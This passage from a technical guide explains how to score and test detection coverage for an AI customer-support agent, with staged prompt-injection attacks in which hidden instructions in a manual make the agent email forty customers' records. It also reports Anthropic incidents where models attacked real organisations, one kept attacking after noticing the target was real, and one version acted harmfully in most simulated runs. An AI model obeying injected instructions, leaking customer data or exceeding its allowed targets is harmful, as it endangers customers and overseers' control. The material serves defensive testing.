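The rules' own makers considered many of them low or medium risk. A risk score combines the likelihood that an alert means an attack with the damage the attack could do, and analysts are less likely to prioritize alerts with low scores. Without these rules, Splunk's coverage fell from 52% to 25% and Elastic's from 48% to 26%. Carbon Black's rules had no risk scores.

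None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. The researchers read MITRE's description of each one to find out why, and sometimes found more than one reason. For 21 techniques, the suggested detection methods were ineffective, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Thirteen techniques targeted systems other than the individual computers that these products monitor, and eight took place on other organisations' platforms, such as social media. A vendor that tried to fill every cell would probably have to add poor rules.

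Another nine techniques depended on the customer's own applications, which a vendor can't know in advance. A vendor also can't know which tool calls to expect from the support agent, so no ready-made product is likely to include a complete rule for them.

Virkud and colleagues also looked at 37 threats, such as particular malicious programs and hacking groups, named in the rules of at least two of the products. The products had no technique label in common for 19 of these threats, and their labels matched completely for only one. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because one product may detect a group's malware and another its use of stolen passwords.

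Vendors sometimes assigned the same behaviour to different tactics. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled its rule command and control, meaning the attacker was communicating with a hijacked machine, while Splunk labelled its rule exfiltration. A company that copied the labels would fill a different row of its matrix depending on which product it had bought.

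A MITRE employee told Virkud and colleagues that such differences might even be good. The researchers accept that experienced analysts can work with the differences when a label only helps explain an alert, but they object to counting labels as a measure of security. A company that assesses cyber risk told them that some of its customers took 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure".

### How one result can be both 100% and 37%

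A coverage figure also depends on the size of the unit counted. In MITRE's 2020 product evaluation, which imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, the security company CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection coverage across all 20 steps of the attack. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) checked that claim against the published results in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*. CrowdStrike's product recorded 152 of the 174 smaller steps within those 20, but raised an alarm for only 64, or 37% of the 174. The researchers say that other vendors' claims were similar.

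MITRE published separate figures for visibility, which counted the attack steps a product had any record of, and analytic coverage, which counted the steps it also identified as malicious. In a detection coverage matrix, a record without an alarm is evidence only for the "queryable" column.

Neither percentage shows which steps a product missed, and some steps matter much more than others. In the 2022 evaluation, a Windows program loaded a malicious file that carried out the next part of the attack. Shen and colleagues found that a product that missed this step would struggle to connect later steps to the start of the attack, but one that missed Microsoft Word loading another malicious file could still trace the attack. For the support agent, reading a poisoned document similarly connects the start of the attack to what follows.

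Comparing a product's figures from one year to the next is also risky, because between rounds MITRE changed its detection categories and how it counted detections.

### Counting the ways to carry out an attack

In September 2026, MITRE proposed a more exact measure called implementation coverage (Feffer, 2026, *Beyond the Heatmap*). It is the share of a technique's known implementations that a set of rules can detect. For example, an attacker can schedule a program on Windows with PowerShell, by editing the Registry (Windows' database of settings), or with the schtasks.exe command. A rule that looks for schtasks.exe misses the other two. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8.

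Feffer adds two measures of a rule's quality. Robustness is how hard the rule is to evade, and precision is how well it separates attacks from ordinary activity. The two can conflict. A rule that looks for one exact malicious sentence is precise, but an attacker can evade it by changing a word. A rule that looks for customer data leaving by email is much harder to evade, but it also flags ordinary emails that contain customer data.

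*Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (Center for Threat-Informed Defense, 2025) lists the five levels MITRE uses to grade robustness. MITRE designed them for ordinary computers and networks, so the support agent examples are only approximate equivalents.

| Level | What the rule depends on | Approximate equivalent for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value that the attacker can change easily | The exact wording of a known malicious email |
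| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings | A pattern of invisible characters that one attack program adds to emails |
| 3 | A tool that is already on the system | An unusual argument in a call to the agent's database tool |
| 4 | Something that some implementations can't avoid | An email from the agent to anyone except the customer who wrote in |
| 5 | Something that the technique can't avoid | Another customer's data leaving the company by any of the agent's tools |

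The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives more credit to records that are harder for an attacker to manipulate. By that reasoning, a rule that reads email recipients from the mail system's log is better than one that reads them from the agent's own requests.

MITRE's Detection Coverage Calculator automatically works out implementation coverage, robustness and precision for rules written in Sigma, an open format not tied to any vendor's product. The software compares each rule's logic and fields with a catalogue of implementations and writes the results to a spreadsheet. MITRE built the catalogue from ATT&CK's examples and from Atomic Red Team, a collection of small attack tests. A result of 8/8 would therefore mean that the rules can observe every implementation in the catalogue, although an attacker might still invent one that it doesn't include.

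MITRE has also published two case studies. The first, *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, from its Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examines 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs and concludes that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or good the coverage is. The second is about Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China. According to the Center, this case shows that high technique coverage can hide missing implementations and weak rules.

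The calculator is of little use for the support agent's own rules. Its data mappings cover the Windows Security log and Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records activity on a Windows computer. Neither is designed to record prompts or an agent's tool calls. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense listed new techniques, case studies and instructions for imitating attacks when it described its additions to ATLAS in May 2026, but no catalogue of implementations.

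Until there is one, the team can write a short list of its own. For the exfiltration row, it might compare the rule on queries for more than 20 records with another that fires when the agent emails anyone except the customer who wrote in:

| Implementation | Large-query rule | Recipient rule |
|---|---|---|
| One query for 40 customers, with the records in a reply to the sender | Fires | Silent |
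| One query for 40 customers, with the records in an email to a different address | Fires | Fires |
| Forty emails, each of which obtains one other customer's record in a reply | Silent | Silent |
| A blind copy of every ordinary reply to an attacker | Silent | Fires |

Each rule covers two of the four tactics, and together they cover three. Neither can catch slow theft, because each query is small and each reply goes to the person who asked. A rule that compares the customer in the query with the sender of the email would catch it.

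The fraction depends on which implementations the team thought to list. A team that forgot slow theft would get a better result, 3/3, so the matrix should show the implementations as well as the fraction. The team can also use them when it turns its mapped rules into a detection score.

### When an attack looks like ordinary work

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique ambiguous when its observable signs are not enough to establish intent. The query for forty customer records is an example, since it could come from a thief or from the wholesaler with forty branches.

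MITRE's answer is to add technique-level, chain-level and peripheral context. For the forty records, technique-level context could be whether all the accounts belong to one company. Chain-level context could include what the agent read before the query and where it sent the result. Peripheral context might be that the sender's address first appeared that morning. An analyst who sees all of this in the alert has a reasonable chance of distinguishing the wholesaler from the thief.

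Context requires more logging, and the company may not be able to afford everything. Center for Threat-Informed Defense therefore looks for the smallest set of log sources and fields that can still support a good rule. It compares log sources on six measures:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | How rich and precise is the data? |
| Noise | How much data does the source produce? |
| Timeliness | How soon after the event does the record arrive? |
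| Robustness | How hard is it for an attacker to evade detection? |
| Coverage | How many implementations can the source reveal? |
| Context | How much does the source help to establish intent? |

Cost is separate because it varies by company. For the forty-record query, the database log would score well on timeliness and noise but poorly on context, since it contains only the agent's account and the number of rows. The gateway's content log would score much higher on context, but it would mean storing and protecting far more data. The companies that took part in the project validated the scoring method, but a team should still try it on its own logs.

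Even good context leaves some cases unresolved. If a thief takes over a customer's account and asks for that customer's own address, every entry in the agent's logs may look normal. The team should give that attack its own line in the list of implementations, with no rule beside it, so that nobody assumes the rule on large queries would catch it.

### What language models can add

If each rule took ten minutes to read, for example, one person would need 50 hours to read 300 rules. A language model can produce a first draft much faster by describing each rule's logic, listing its fields and suggesting a row in the matrix.

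MITRE already uses language models for related work. Feffer says a language model broke down ATT&CK's examples and the Atomic Red Team tests into the steps that make up the implementation catalogue, but gives no error rate. In its work on ambiguous techniques, MITRE gave an AI model detailed instructions for scoring log sources and used it to extend its own scoring to more cases. MITRE says the model could reproduce its staff's manual analysis.

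UltraViolet Cyber says its commercial platform, Equinox, uses AI and automation to compare a customer's rules and log sources with both ATT&CK and ATLAS in under 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026). In one trial, the customer's rules covered 59 of 222 techniques, and the review found that adding UltraViolet's recommended rules could raise that to 136. These figures count techniques, not the different ways of implementing each one. The company says it checks that rules can fire on the customer's data and has its engineers review every recommended rule.

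The measured accuracy of automatic mapping depends on whose labels are treated as correct. Elastic and Splunk labeled almost the same nslookup rule differently, so a model that matched one company's label would be wrong by the other's standard. Virkud and colleagues suggest software that recommends labels, and note that the right label can depend on what else was happening when the rule fired.

The support agent's team can run its own test. Two people each map the same 30 rules by hand and settle their differences, and then the model maps those rules without seeing the answers. The team should count separately the rules that the model put in the wrong row. These mistakes are worse than omissions because they make the matrix show coverage that doesn't exist, so nobody looks for the missing rule.

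## Scoring each row

Four of the support agent's five observable rows now have a detection rule with a matching label. The defense impairment row has none, because the team struck out "Gateway logging disabled" after finding that it could not fire. A matching label is weak evidence that anyone would notice an attack, even though counting labels would put coverage at 80%. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of public detection rules in the Sigma format, found that rule writers choose the ATT&CK labels themselves and that no process checks those labels against what the rules match. Of the 3,110 rules in the main collection, 348 are labeled with a tactic but no technique, so readers can't tell from the label which attack the rule was meant to detect.

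Labels can also change suddenly. On 29 April 2026, a day after MITRE released version 19 of ATT&CK, the collection's maintainers relabelled their rules in a single update. Such an update can move a rule to a different row without making it any better at detecting an attack, so a detection score should depend on what the team has seen happen, not on the rule's label.

### DeTT&CT's three scores

DeTT&CT, the free tool that Mitropoulos recommends for rating log sources, also scores visibility and detection. Marcus Bakker and Ruben Bouman developed it at the cyber defence centre of Rabobank, a Dutch bank, and released it in 2019. It keeps three kinds of score apart, according to NVISO's *DeTT&CT*, a security company's guide to the tool:

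| Score | What it applies to | Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Each log source | One score for each of five criteria | Completeness of devices, completeness of fields, timeliness, consistency and retention |
| Visibility | Each technique | 0 to 4 | Whether the logs are good enough to capture evidence of the technique |
| Detection | Each technique | −1 to 5 | How well the detection rules work against the technique |

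In Mitropoulos's examples, visibility might be 3 if the logs show that a program started but not what instructions it received. The support agent's equivalent would be a tool-call log that omits arguments. A detection score of 3 means that a rule works against known patterns but probably misses variations, such as a disguised command. A 4 or 5 requires rules that detect behaviour and combine several logs. He thinks, based on almost 20 years of work rather than a survey, that most organisations that score themselves honestly get around 3 on their best-covered techniques and much lower on the rest.

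DeTT&CT can estimate visibility automatically by comparing the log sources a team lists with the kinds of data ATT&CK recommends for each technique. In NVISO's example, ATT&CK recommends four kinds of data for one technique and the company has two, so the tool puts that technique in the 26–50% band.

Such counts are only a starting point. Bakker and Bouman (2019), in *Mapping your blue team to ATT&CK™*, recommend scoring visibility by hand because one source can matter more than another. For the support agent's exfiltration row, a log of email recipients is more useful than a log of network connections, although each would add one to the count. Bakker adds in *DeTT&CT* that ATT&CK's lists of useful data are not always complete. People also have to enter the detection scores by hand, so the tool can't check whether a rule works.

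Two of the tool's default settings can mislead a team in a hurry. Switching on a log source sets all its quality scores to 1, whether or not anyone has examined it. The tool's generated list of techniques and their visibility scores also omits every technique that scores 0, which are the attacks the company has the least chance of seeing, unless the user adds an option to include them.

The support agent's team would also have trouble entering its rows in the tool. The tool's documentation, Rabobank CDC's *DeTTECT* (2019), lists support for ATT&CK's Enterprise, Mobile and ICS (industrial control systems) sections but doesn't mention ATLAS, which supplies the techniques in four of the team's six rows.

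It is also unclear how well DeTT&CT works with the current version of ATT&CK. Its latest release, 2.0.0, came out in April 2025, and MITRE has since published versions 18, 19 and 20 of the catalogue. In version 18, MITRE changed how ATT&CK describes detection, which matters because the tool takes its list of useful data from ATT&CK. MITRE added the Defense Impairment tactic in version 19, so a team can check compatibility by trying to enter a Defense Impairment technique from version 20. SANS's companion scorecard for the tool still has 14 tactics, one fewer than MITRE now lists for Enterprise.

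A spreadsheet is enough for a matrix of 17 rows. The team can still copy two features of DeTT&CT, which allows separate scores for different kinds of system, such as Windows and Linux computers, and keeps a dated history of each score.

### A scale that depends on tests

A scale with many levels can be hard to apply consistently. The *MITRE-ATT&CK Scoring definition* (2026) from ServiceNow, a business software company, has six levels from "None" to "Excellent". Each level combines factors such as data quality, detection speed, the number of false alarms and how difficult the rules are to evade. A rule that raises real-time alerts but many false alarms doesn't fit any level, so two people could reasonably score it differently. "Poor" and "Fair" allow many false alarms but describe detection that isn't in real time, while "Good" requires that the organisation can easily filter false alarms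 out.

Adding up separate marks can also give a high score to data that can't be used to detect the attack. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of network data for detecting attacks on the energy sector, asks five yes-or-no questions about each data set and adds 0.2 for every "yes". One question is whether the data contains the features needed to detect the attack. A data set without them could still get 0.8 if the other four answers were "yes".

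The support agent's team uses a simpler scale of its own, which is not an industry standard:

| Score | What the team must have shown |
|---|---|
| 0 | No record of the attack |
| 1 | A record exists, but it is not queryable |
| 2 | The record is queryable, so someone who looks for the attack can find it |
| 3 | An alert fired in a staged attack, with the number of runs noted |
| 4 | The alert fired and the responsible person acted within the set time |

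A row can have a score only if it also meets the requirements for every lower score. A good alert therefore can't make up for a missing log, as it could if points were added together. *Self-Assessment*, a guide for detection teams that use AI, similarly says to choose the level below when a level is only partly true.

A record counts towards a score of 1 only if it would help someone recognise the attack. For a score of 2, the person on duty must have passed a timed drill. The team has to set the time limit for a score of 4 before the test, because without one, any response can look quick enough.

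A live rule can detect an attack, but its row can't score above 1 if the SIEM doesn't store the rule's events, because nobody can search them afterwards. The low score is a useful warning, but someone could take it to mean that the rule is worthless and delete it. To prevent this, the team should write "live alert, fired in 5 of 5 runs" beside the score.

### The support agent's scores

The results below, including the numbers of runs, are illustrative.

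| Row | Labelled rule | Detection score | Reason | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (prompt injection) | Yes | 2 | Analysts can search the emails, but the rule has never fired in a test | Guardrail, untested |
| Persistence (poisoned refund policy) | Yes | 1 | Older retrieval records are in a cold archive | None |
| Credential access | Yes | 3 | The alert fired in 8 of 10 runs | None |
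| Exfiltration | Yes | 3 | The alert fired in 6 of 10 runs | None |
| Defense impairment | No | 0 | The gateway's log doesn't show that anyone switched off the content log | Only two administrators can change the setting, untested |
| Resource development | No | Unobservable | The attacker works outside the company's systems | None |

The persistence row gets 1 because the analyst failed a question about a document from two months earlier. Restoring the archived entries took too long. The analyst did find version 12 of the refund policy in 25 minutes during the second drill, but that version was only three days old. The row does have a rule labelled "persistence", but it came with a vendor's product, the team can't read its logic, and no test has made it fire.

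Defense impairment gets 0 because an analyst can't tell whether an administrator turned the content log off or on. The gateway logs every change to its settings, but the field that would show this is empty.

The two scores of 3 come from staged attacks that began with instructions hidden in a supplier's manual. They don't measure coverage of the same thefts when the instructions arrive in a customer's email. Shen and colleagues found that how well products recorded the same technique varied widely between MITRE evaluations, and concluded that a technique is too coarse a unit for measuring coverage. The team should therefore record, beside every score of 3 or 4, which implementation it staged and what share of known implementations its rules cover.

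The prevention column contains descriptions and, once a test has been run, the number of staged attacks blocked. It doesn't use a score from 0 to 4 because that would tempt someone to add the two columns together. The column shows that the company has no tested control against any of these attacks.

Going by the labels, the company covers four of the five observable rows, but only two of the five have a score of 3 and none has a 4. A manager who saw only the labels might think the company was nearly finished.

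### Why the average is misleading

The average of the five scores is

(2 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 0) ÷ 5 = 1.8

which suggests that the analysts can search for most attacks. But a company with scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 has the same average. That company has no proven alerts, but its logs would contain some trace of every attack. The support agent's company has two proven alerts, and an intruder who switches off the content log would leave no useful record of having done so.

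The zero for defense impairment also weakens the rows that depend on the content log. Their scores assume the log is working, so an intruder could lower several of them by changing one setting. Averaging the rows understates this effect because the defense impairment row counts for only one-fifth of the average.

The scores rank levels of coverage, but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. Moving from 0 to 1 might take a change to one setting, while moving from 3 to 4 might require a night shift. If the team changed only one score, the average would rise to 2.0 whether it improved credential access from 3 to 4 or repaired the log and moved defense impairment from 0 to 1.

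*Self-Assessment* also tells teams not to average their scores, on the grounds that the weakest area limits the safety of the whole programme. But the lowest score isn't a good summary, because an attacker who steals data has to take steps covered by several rows, and the company may notice any one of them. It is better to report the whole spread: one row at 0, one at 1, one at 2, two at 3, none at 4, and one unobservable.

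### The chance of noticing one theft

A score of 3 shows that an alert can fire, but not how often the company would notice a theft. The team can estimate that rate for the exfiltration row by multiplying the chances of success at each step. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Chance if the previous steps succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The systems log the theft | 0.95 | 0.95 |
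| The record is queryable | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| The rule fires | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The responsible person acts in time | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The full calculation is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.36

so the company would notice and act on about one theft in three. No single step looks disastrous, and the average of the four figures is 0.79. The result is much lower because a theft goes undetected if any one step fails.

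Each figure has to be conditional on the steps before it. The 0.60 is the rule's success rate when the logs are complete and searchable, so the team checked the logs before each of its ten staged runs. If someone measured the rule on all thefts, including those that the systems failed to log, the rate would be about 0.51. Multiplying that rate by the two logging figures would count the same failures twice and give a final estimate of 0.31.

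The calculation can also help the team choose what to improve. If it could make one step perfect and leave the others unchanged, the overall chance would become:

| Step made perfect | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| Logging | 0.38 |
| Searching | 0.40 |
| Response | 0.51 |
| Rule | 0.60 |

More logging would barely help, although it is often the easiest thing to buy. Improving the rule would help most.

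The team shouldn't rely on the second decimal place. Six alerts in ten runs is weak evidence for 0.60, and the response figure may come from past alerts about different attacks. The estimate also applies only to the implementation the team staged. If the attacker instead steals one customer's record in each of forty emails, neither of the exfiltration rules from the mapping step fires, so the third figure and the product are both 0.

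### How false alarms affect the score

A rule that raised an alert for every session would fire in every staged attack and get a 3, but no analyst could use it. The team therefore needs to know how many of a rule's alerts are real.

Consider a much larger agent than the support agent, with 200,000 sessions a day, of which 5 are malicious. Its detection rule catches 90% of the malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. These are illustrative figures, and most people would call it a good rule. It produces

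5 × 0.9 = 4.5 real alerts a day

199,995 × 0.001 ≈ 200 false alarms a day

and the share of alerts that are real is

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 200) ≈ 2.2%

An analyst who opens an alert has about a 1 in 45 chance of finding an attack. At five minutes each, reviewing all the alerts would take 17 hours a day. The rule is reasonable, but harmless sessions outnumber malicious ones by 40,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more alerts than the attacks do.

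Catching more attacks would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real, which would be 2.4% even if the rule caught all five. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise the share to about 18% and leave the analysts with two hours of work a day.

The support agent handles only 800 sessions a day. With the same rule and the same proportion of attacks, it would have one malicious session every fifty days, and the same small share of its alerts would be real. But there would be less than one false alarm a day, so an analyst could check each one properly. A team should record both the share of alerts that are real and the number of alerts a day, because the number determines whether anyone has time to check them.

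False alarms also reduce the last figure in the exfiltration calculation, the chance that someone acts on the alert. If analysts had time to open only a quarter of their alerts, chosen at random, that chance would be at most 0.25 instead of 0.70. The overall chance of noticing the theft would fall from 0.36 to at most 0.13, even with the same logs and rule.

The usual remedy is to add exclusions, which are conditions under which a rule doesn't raise an alert. *The Exclusion Ratchet* is named for the way they accumulate and persist in collections of rules. If the team excludes the wholesaler with forty branches from the rule on large queries, an attacker who takes over the wholesaler's email account could request forty records without raising an alert. The team should record every exclusion beside the score and repeat the staged attack after adding one, because the earlier result came from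 testing the rule without that exclusion.

A test for a score of 4 can reveal some of these problems. If the staged attack's alert goes into the ordinary queue and the analysts don't know which alert it is, they have to find it among the false alarms within the time limit.

### Who should score, and on what evidence

The person who writes a rule knows it best but tends to focus on the attacks it catches. That person should supply the evidence, and an analyst who works ordinary shifts should assign the score, because the analyst knows which logs are accessible overnight. An engineer who runs the support agent should confirm that the evidence matches how the agent works now. In a company with two security staff, one can propose the scores and the other can try to disprove them.

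Each score needs evidence that a stranger could check:

| Score | Evidence to attach |
|---|---|
| 0 | The logs that someone examined and the searches that found nothing |
| 1 | A sample record, and the reason nobody could search the log in time |
| 2 | The saved search, the date of the drill and the time it took |
| 3 | A description of the staged attack, the number of runs and alerts, the rule's version and exclusions, and its false alarms per week |
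| 4 | The time of the alert, the name of the person who acted, what they did and when |

Even a 0 needs evidence, because someone may have looked in the wrong log. *Self-Assessment* calls a score with no evidence "aspirational". If the team can't produce the evidence for a 3, the score drops to whatever the remaining evidence supports. Mitropoulos similarly considers an honest 3 more useful than an optimistic 5 in DeTT&CT.

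When two people disagree, the lower score should stand until a test resolves the disagreement. *Mind the Gap* used this rule for its two scorers, the language models Claude and Gemini, to avoid overstating coverage. People should also write down why they disagreed. One may have been thinking of a theft through one large query and the other of a slow theft through forty emails, in which case each score could be right for a different implementation.

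*Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used four language models and set its rules for tied votes in advance. When two models rated a technique as indirectly covered and two rated it as not covered, the researchers excluded it, which removed 12 of 68 techniques. This rule makes sense for a study meant to report only confident matches, but in a detection coverage matrix it would remove some of the rows that most need attention.

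Agreement between scorers, whether people or models, is limited evidence that a score is correct. Four scorers who have all read the same label can agree that a rule works even though it has never fired.

Scores also go out of date. *Self-Assessment* suggests scoring again every quarter and after significant events, including an AI-related incident or a change involving the model's provider. If the support agent's vendor updates the model, the agent may respond differently to hidden instructions, and the ten staged runs will have tested a version the company no longer uses. The team should keep the old scores with their dates. Bakker and Bouman show how to filter DeTT&CT's score history by date to see a team's past coverage. After an incident, that history would show whether the team had known about the gap.

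### Marking an unknown

Some rows will have no evidence at first. Bakker acknowledges that scoring every technique is a lot of work and suggests that teams may score only what they know. The remaining rows should contain the word "unknown", which has a different meaning from the two entries that people are most likely to confuse it with:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Someone checked and found no record |
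| Unknown | Nobody has checked, or the results conflict |
| Unobservable | No log that the company controls could record the attack |

A row with unknown coverage shouldn't get a numeric score. *Mind the Gap* gives inconclusive evidence a value of 0.25, between no coverage (0) and partial coverage (0.5). In a detection coverage matrix, that would let a team raise its average by not checking a row it expected to score 0.

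Leaving the cell blank is no better, because a reader may think the row doesn't apply. Leaving unknown rows out of the total also inflates the result. If nobody had tested the support agent's credential access row, one of the four remaining rows, or 25%, would score 3. It would be more accurate to report that one or two of the five observable rows reach 3, and that the team doesn't yet know which.

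### Numbers or yes and no

Yes-or-no answers are quicker to give than scores and easier to agree on. People are less likely to disagree about whether an alert fired in the test on 6 October than about whether a row is "Good" or "Very Good".

A single yes or no is a weak score because it depends on where someone draws the line. The support agent's company covers four observable rows if "covered" means having a labelled rule, three if it means that a record is queryable, and two if it means that an alert has fired in a test. Feffer makes a similar complaint about coverage charts, on which two organisations can both mark a technique green despite having very different capabilities. A "no" is also too vague to act on, because it doesn't show that the persistence row needs a faster archive and the initial access row needs a test.

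The scale from 0 to 4 is based on four yes-or-no questions. Does a record exist? Can the person on duty search it? Did an alert fire in a staged attack? Did the responsible person act in time? The score is the number of "yes" answers before the first "no". A team that dislikes numbers can keep the four answers as columns instead, which also preserves detail that the score omits. For example, a live rule whose events nobody can search would score only 1, but the columns would show "yes, no, yes".

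Numbers make it easier to sort a matrix of 17 rows or see which rows have changed since the last quarter. Probabilities are worth estimating only for a few important rows, such as exfiltration, because each one needs repeated tests and the result can look more exact than it is. The most useful single figure for managers is the number of observable rows in which an alert has fired in a test. The support agent's figure is two out of five.

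## Checking the scores with staged attacks and past incidents

Each of the support agent's two scores of 3 is based on ten staged attacks. How reliable the scores are depends on how the team ran those attacks and how many times. Incidents at other companies can reveal weaknesses the team hadn't thought to test for.

### A staged attack from start to finish

For the exfiltration row, the team tests whether the SOC would notice the agent emailing forty customers' records to a stranger. The staged attack begins with instructions hidden in a supplier's product manual.

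The team first gets written permission from the people responsible for the support agent, the customer database and the SOC. The permission lists the systems the test may touch and names one person who can stop it. That person has to be reachable throughout, in case an analyst starts calling customers or the police. The team should also read the model vendor's terms, because the vendor could mistake the test for abuse and suspend the company's account.

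Next, the team adds forty invented customers to the database and writes instructions that cover only those customers. Their names appear nowhere else, so a search for them will find every copy the test leaves behind. The stranger's address is a mailbox the company owns. The manual describes an invented product, so the agent should read it only when the test email asks about that product. With a real product, an ordinary customer's question could set off the attack.

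Careless tests can do real damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into three real organisations during exercises that were supposed to involve only invented targets. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises left the models connected. One invented target had the same name as a real company's website, and the instructions set no limits on where the models could look. The support agent's team should therefore check which outside systems the agent can reach before each run, and use only names and addresses that the team's own company controls.

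The SOC manager knows about the test, but the analysts on duty don't, because people who expect an attack watch their queue more closely. The team sets a time limit for the response beforehand, 30 minutes in this example, and records when each step happens. All the times below are illustrative.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The test email arrives and asks about the invented product |
| 10:00:08 | The database log records a query for 40 invented customers |
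| 10:00:14 | The agent emails their records to the test mailbox |
| 10:02 | The database record reaches the SIEM |
| 10:04 | The detection rule raises an alert |
| 10:31 | An analyst opens the alert |
| 10:42 | The analyst suspends the agent |

The response took 42 minutes, so the row's score stays at 3 instead of rising to 4. The alert spent 27 of those minutes in the queue. Even if the rule had fired the moment the email arrived, the analyst would have been eight minutes over the limit, so the company should look at how analysts choose which alert to open first.

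Afterwards, the team removes the manual, tells the analysts about the test and asks how they reached their decisions. It then searches for the invented names before deleting the records. If the names turn up in a system that nobody had listed as a log source, the team has found another place where real customers' data may be collecting.

### Why one run is not enough

A conventional attack program usually does much the same thing each time it runs on the same computer, but a language model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random. The same manual can therefore lead the support agent to send forty records on one run and ignore the instructions on the next. The agent can also carry out the theft in different ways. If it makes five queries for eight customers each, a rule that flags any query returning more than 20 records will miss the theft.

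In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic reran parts of the recorded exercises. One model had originally stopped its attack after realising that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Someone who had seen only the original run would have thought the model more cautious than it was.

Results can also change with the model version. Anthropic built a simulated version of one exercise and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. But the difference is large enough to justify repeating staged attacks whenever the support agent's vendor updates its model.

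The team also has to separate the runs in which the theft happened from those in which it didn't. Suppose the team sent 14 test emails to get its ten thefts, because the agent ignored the hidden instructions four times (illustrative figures). For the exfiltration row, those four attempts test only prevention, since no data left and the rule had nothing to detect. The rule raised alerts in six of the other ten, so its detection rate is 60%. Dividing by all 14 would give 43%, which wrongly counts the four attempts without a theft as missed detections. The team can also change this row's prevention entry from "None" to "Model ignored the instructions in 4 of 14 attempts".

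If the model ignores nearly every attempt, the team can have the application make the tool calls itself in a test session. The theft then happens every time, much as MITRE switches off blocking when it tests how well security products detect attacks. This tests the logs, the rule and the analyst, but not the different ways the model might carry out the instructions, so the team still needs some runs with the model in control.

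### How much ten runs can prove

Six alerts in ten runs suggest a detection rate of 60%, but rules with quite different true rates could easily produce the same result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If the team repeated the ten-run experiment many times and calculated a new range each time, at least 95% of the ranges would include the true rate.

For six alerts in ten runs, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Six or more alerts would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 26%, as would six or fewer if it were 88%.

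The credential access rule fired in eight of its ten runs, which gives an interval of about 44% to 97%. The two intervals overlap so much that the team can't conclude that this rule is better than the exfiltration rule. The uncertainty also carries over to the earlier estimate that the company would notice and act on about one theft in three. With the other three steps unchanged, the overall chance could be anywhere from

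0.95 × 0.90 × 0.26 × 0.70 ≈ 0.16

to

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.88 × 0.70 ≈ 0.53

A perfect result from a few runs is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a rule fires in five runs out of five. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of that result is *p*⁵. For a rate of 55%, this is

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

so a rule that misses almost half of all attacks would still pass the test one time in twenty. The team can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is at least 55%. The same calculation for longer unbroken runs of alerts gives:

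| Result | Lowest rate the team can claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

A single miss makes the 95% target much harder to reach, because the team would then need 92 alerts in 93 runs to claim it.

Few companies will want to stage 59 attacks for every row, and most don't need to, because a short test is enough to expose a bad rule. If a rule misses all ten staged attacks, its true detection rate is at most 26% at the same level of confidence. The team can start with five runs, repair any rule that does badly, and keep longer tests for the rules it depends on most.

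The team can send the alerts from most of these runs to a separate queue and count them there, without involving the analysts. Only a few runs should go to the SOC unannounced, because analysts who have handled two tests in a week will expect a third. The company will therefore always have weaker evidence about how its analysts respond than about how its detection rules perform.

The calculations assume that the runs are independent and take place under the conditions of a real attack. Ten runs on a Tuesday morning can't reveal a fault that stops the database log at weekends. The team should spread its runs over different days and shifts and vary the wording of the test email. It should also keep a separate count for each implementation. If it combined one-query thefts with slow thefts, a rule that caught all the one-query thefts and none of the slow ones could appear to work half the time.

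### Tools for staging and replaying attacks

MITRE has started building tools to imitate the attacks in ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense had helped produce guidance and scripts, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The scripts use Ansible, a program that sets up computers automatically, and let the user choose which model to attack. MITRE planned to publish the code and add plugins for Caldera, its software for running imitated attacks.

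The chatbot scenario resembles the attack in the support agent's initial access row, so it could save the team some preparation. The team would still have to adapt it to the agent's documents and tools, and someone would have to check whether the SOC noticed the attack.

Petri, a testing program that Anthropic has released to the public, uses an automated tester to put a model in a simulated situation and see whether it misbehaves. The results can help a company prevent misbehavior by informing its choice of model or helping it write better standing instructions. They don't contribute to a detection score, because simulated misbehavior never reaches the company's logs or analysts.

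The team can also replay a recorded attack through its detection rules. Anthropic did this with three of its incidents, using several programs that monitor or block a model's actions. One program would have blocked 66% of the model's actions in one incident but only 7% in another. A company that had tested it only on the first incident would have overestimated how well it would work on the second.

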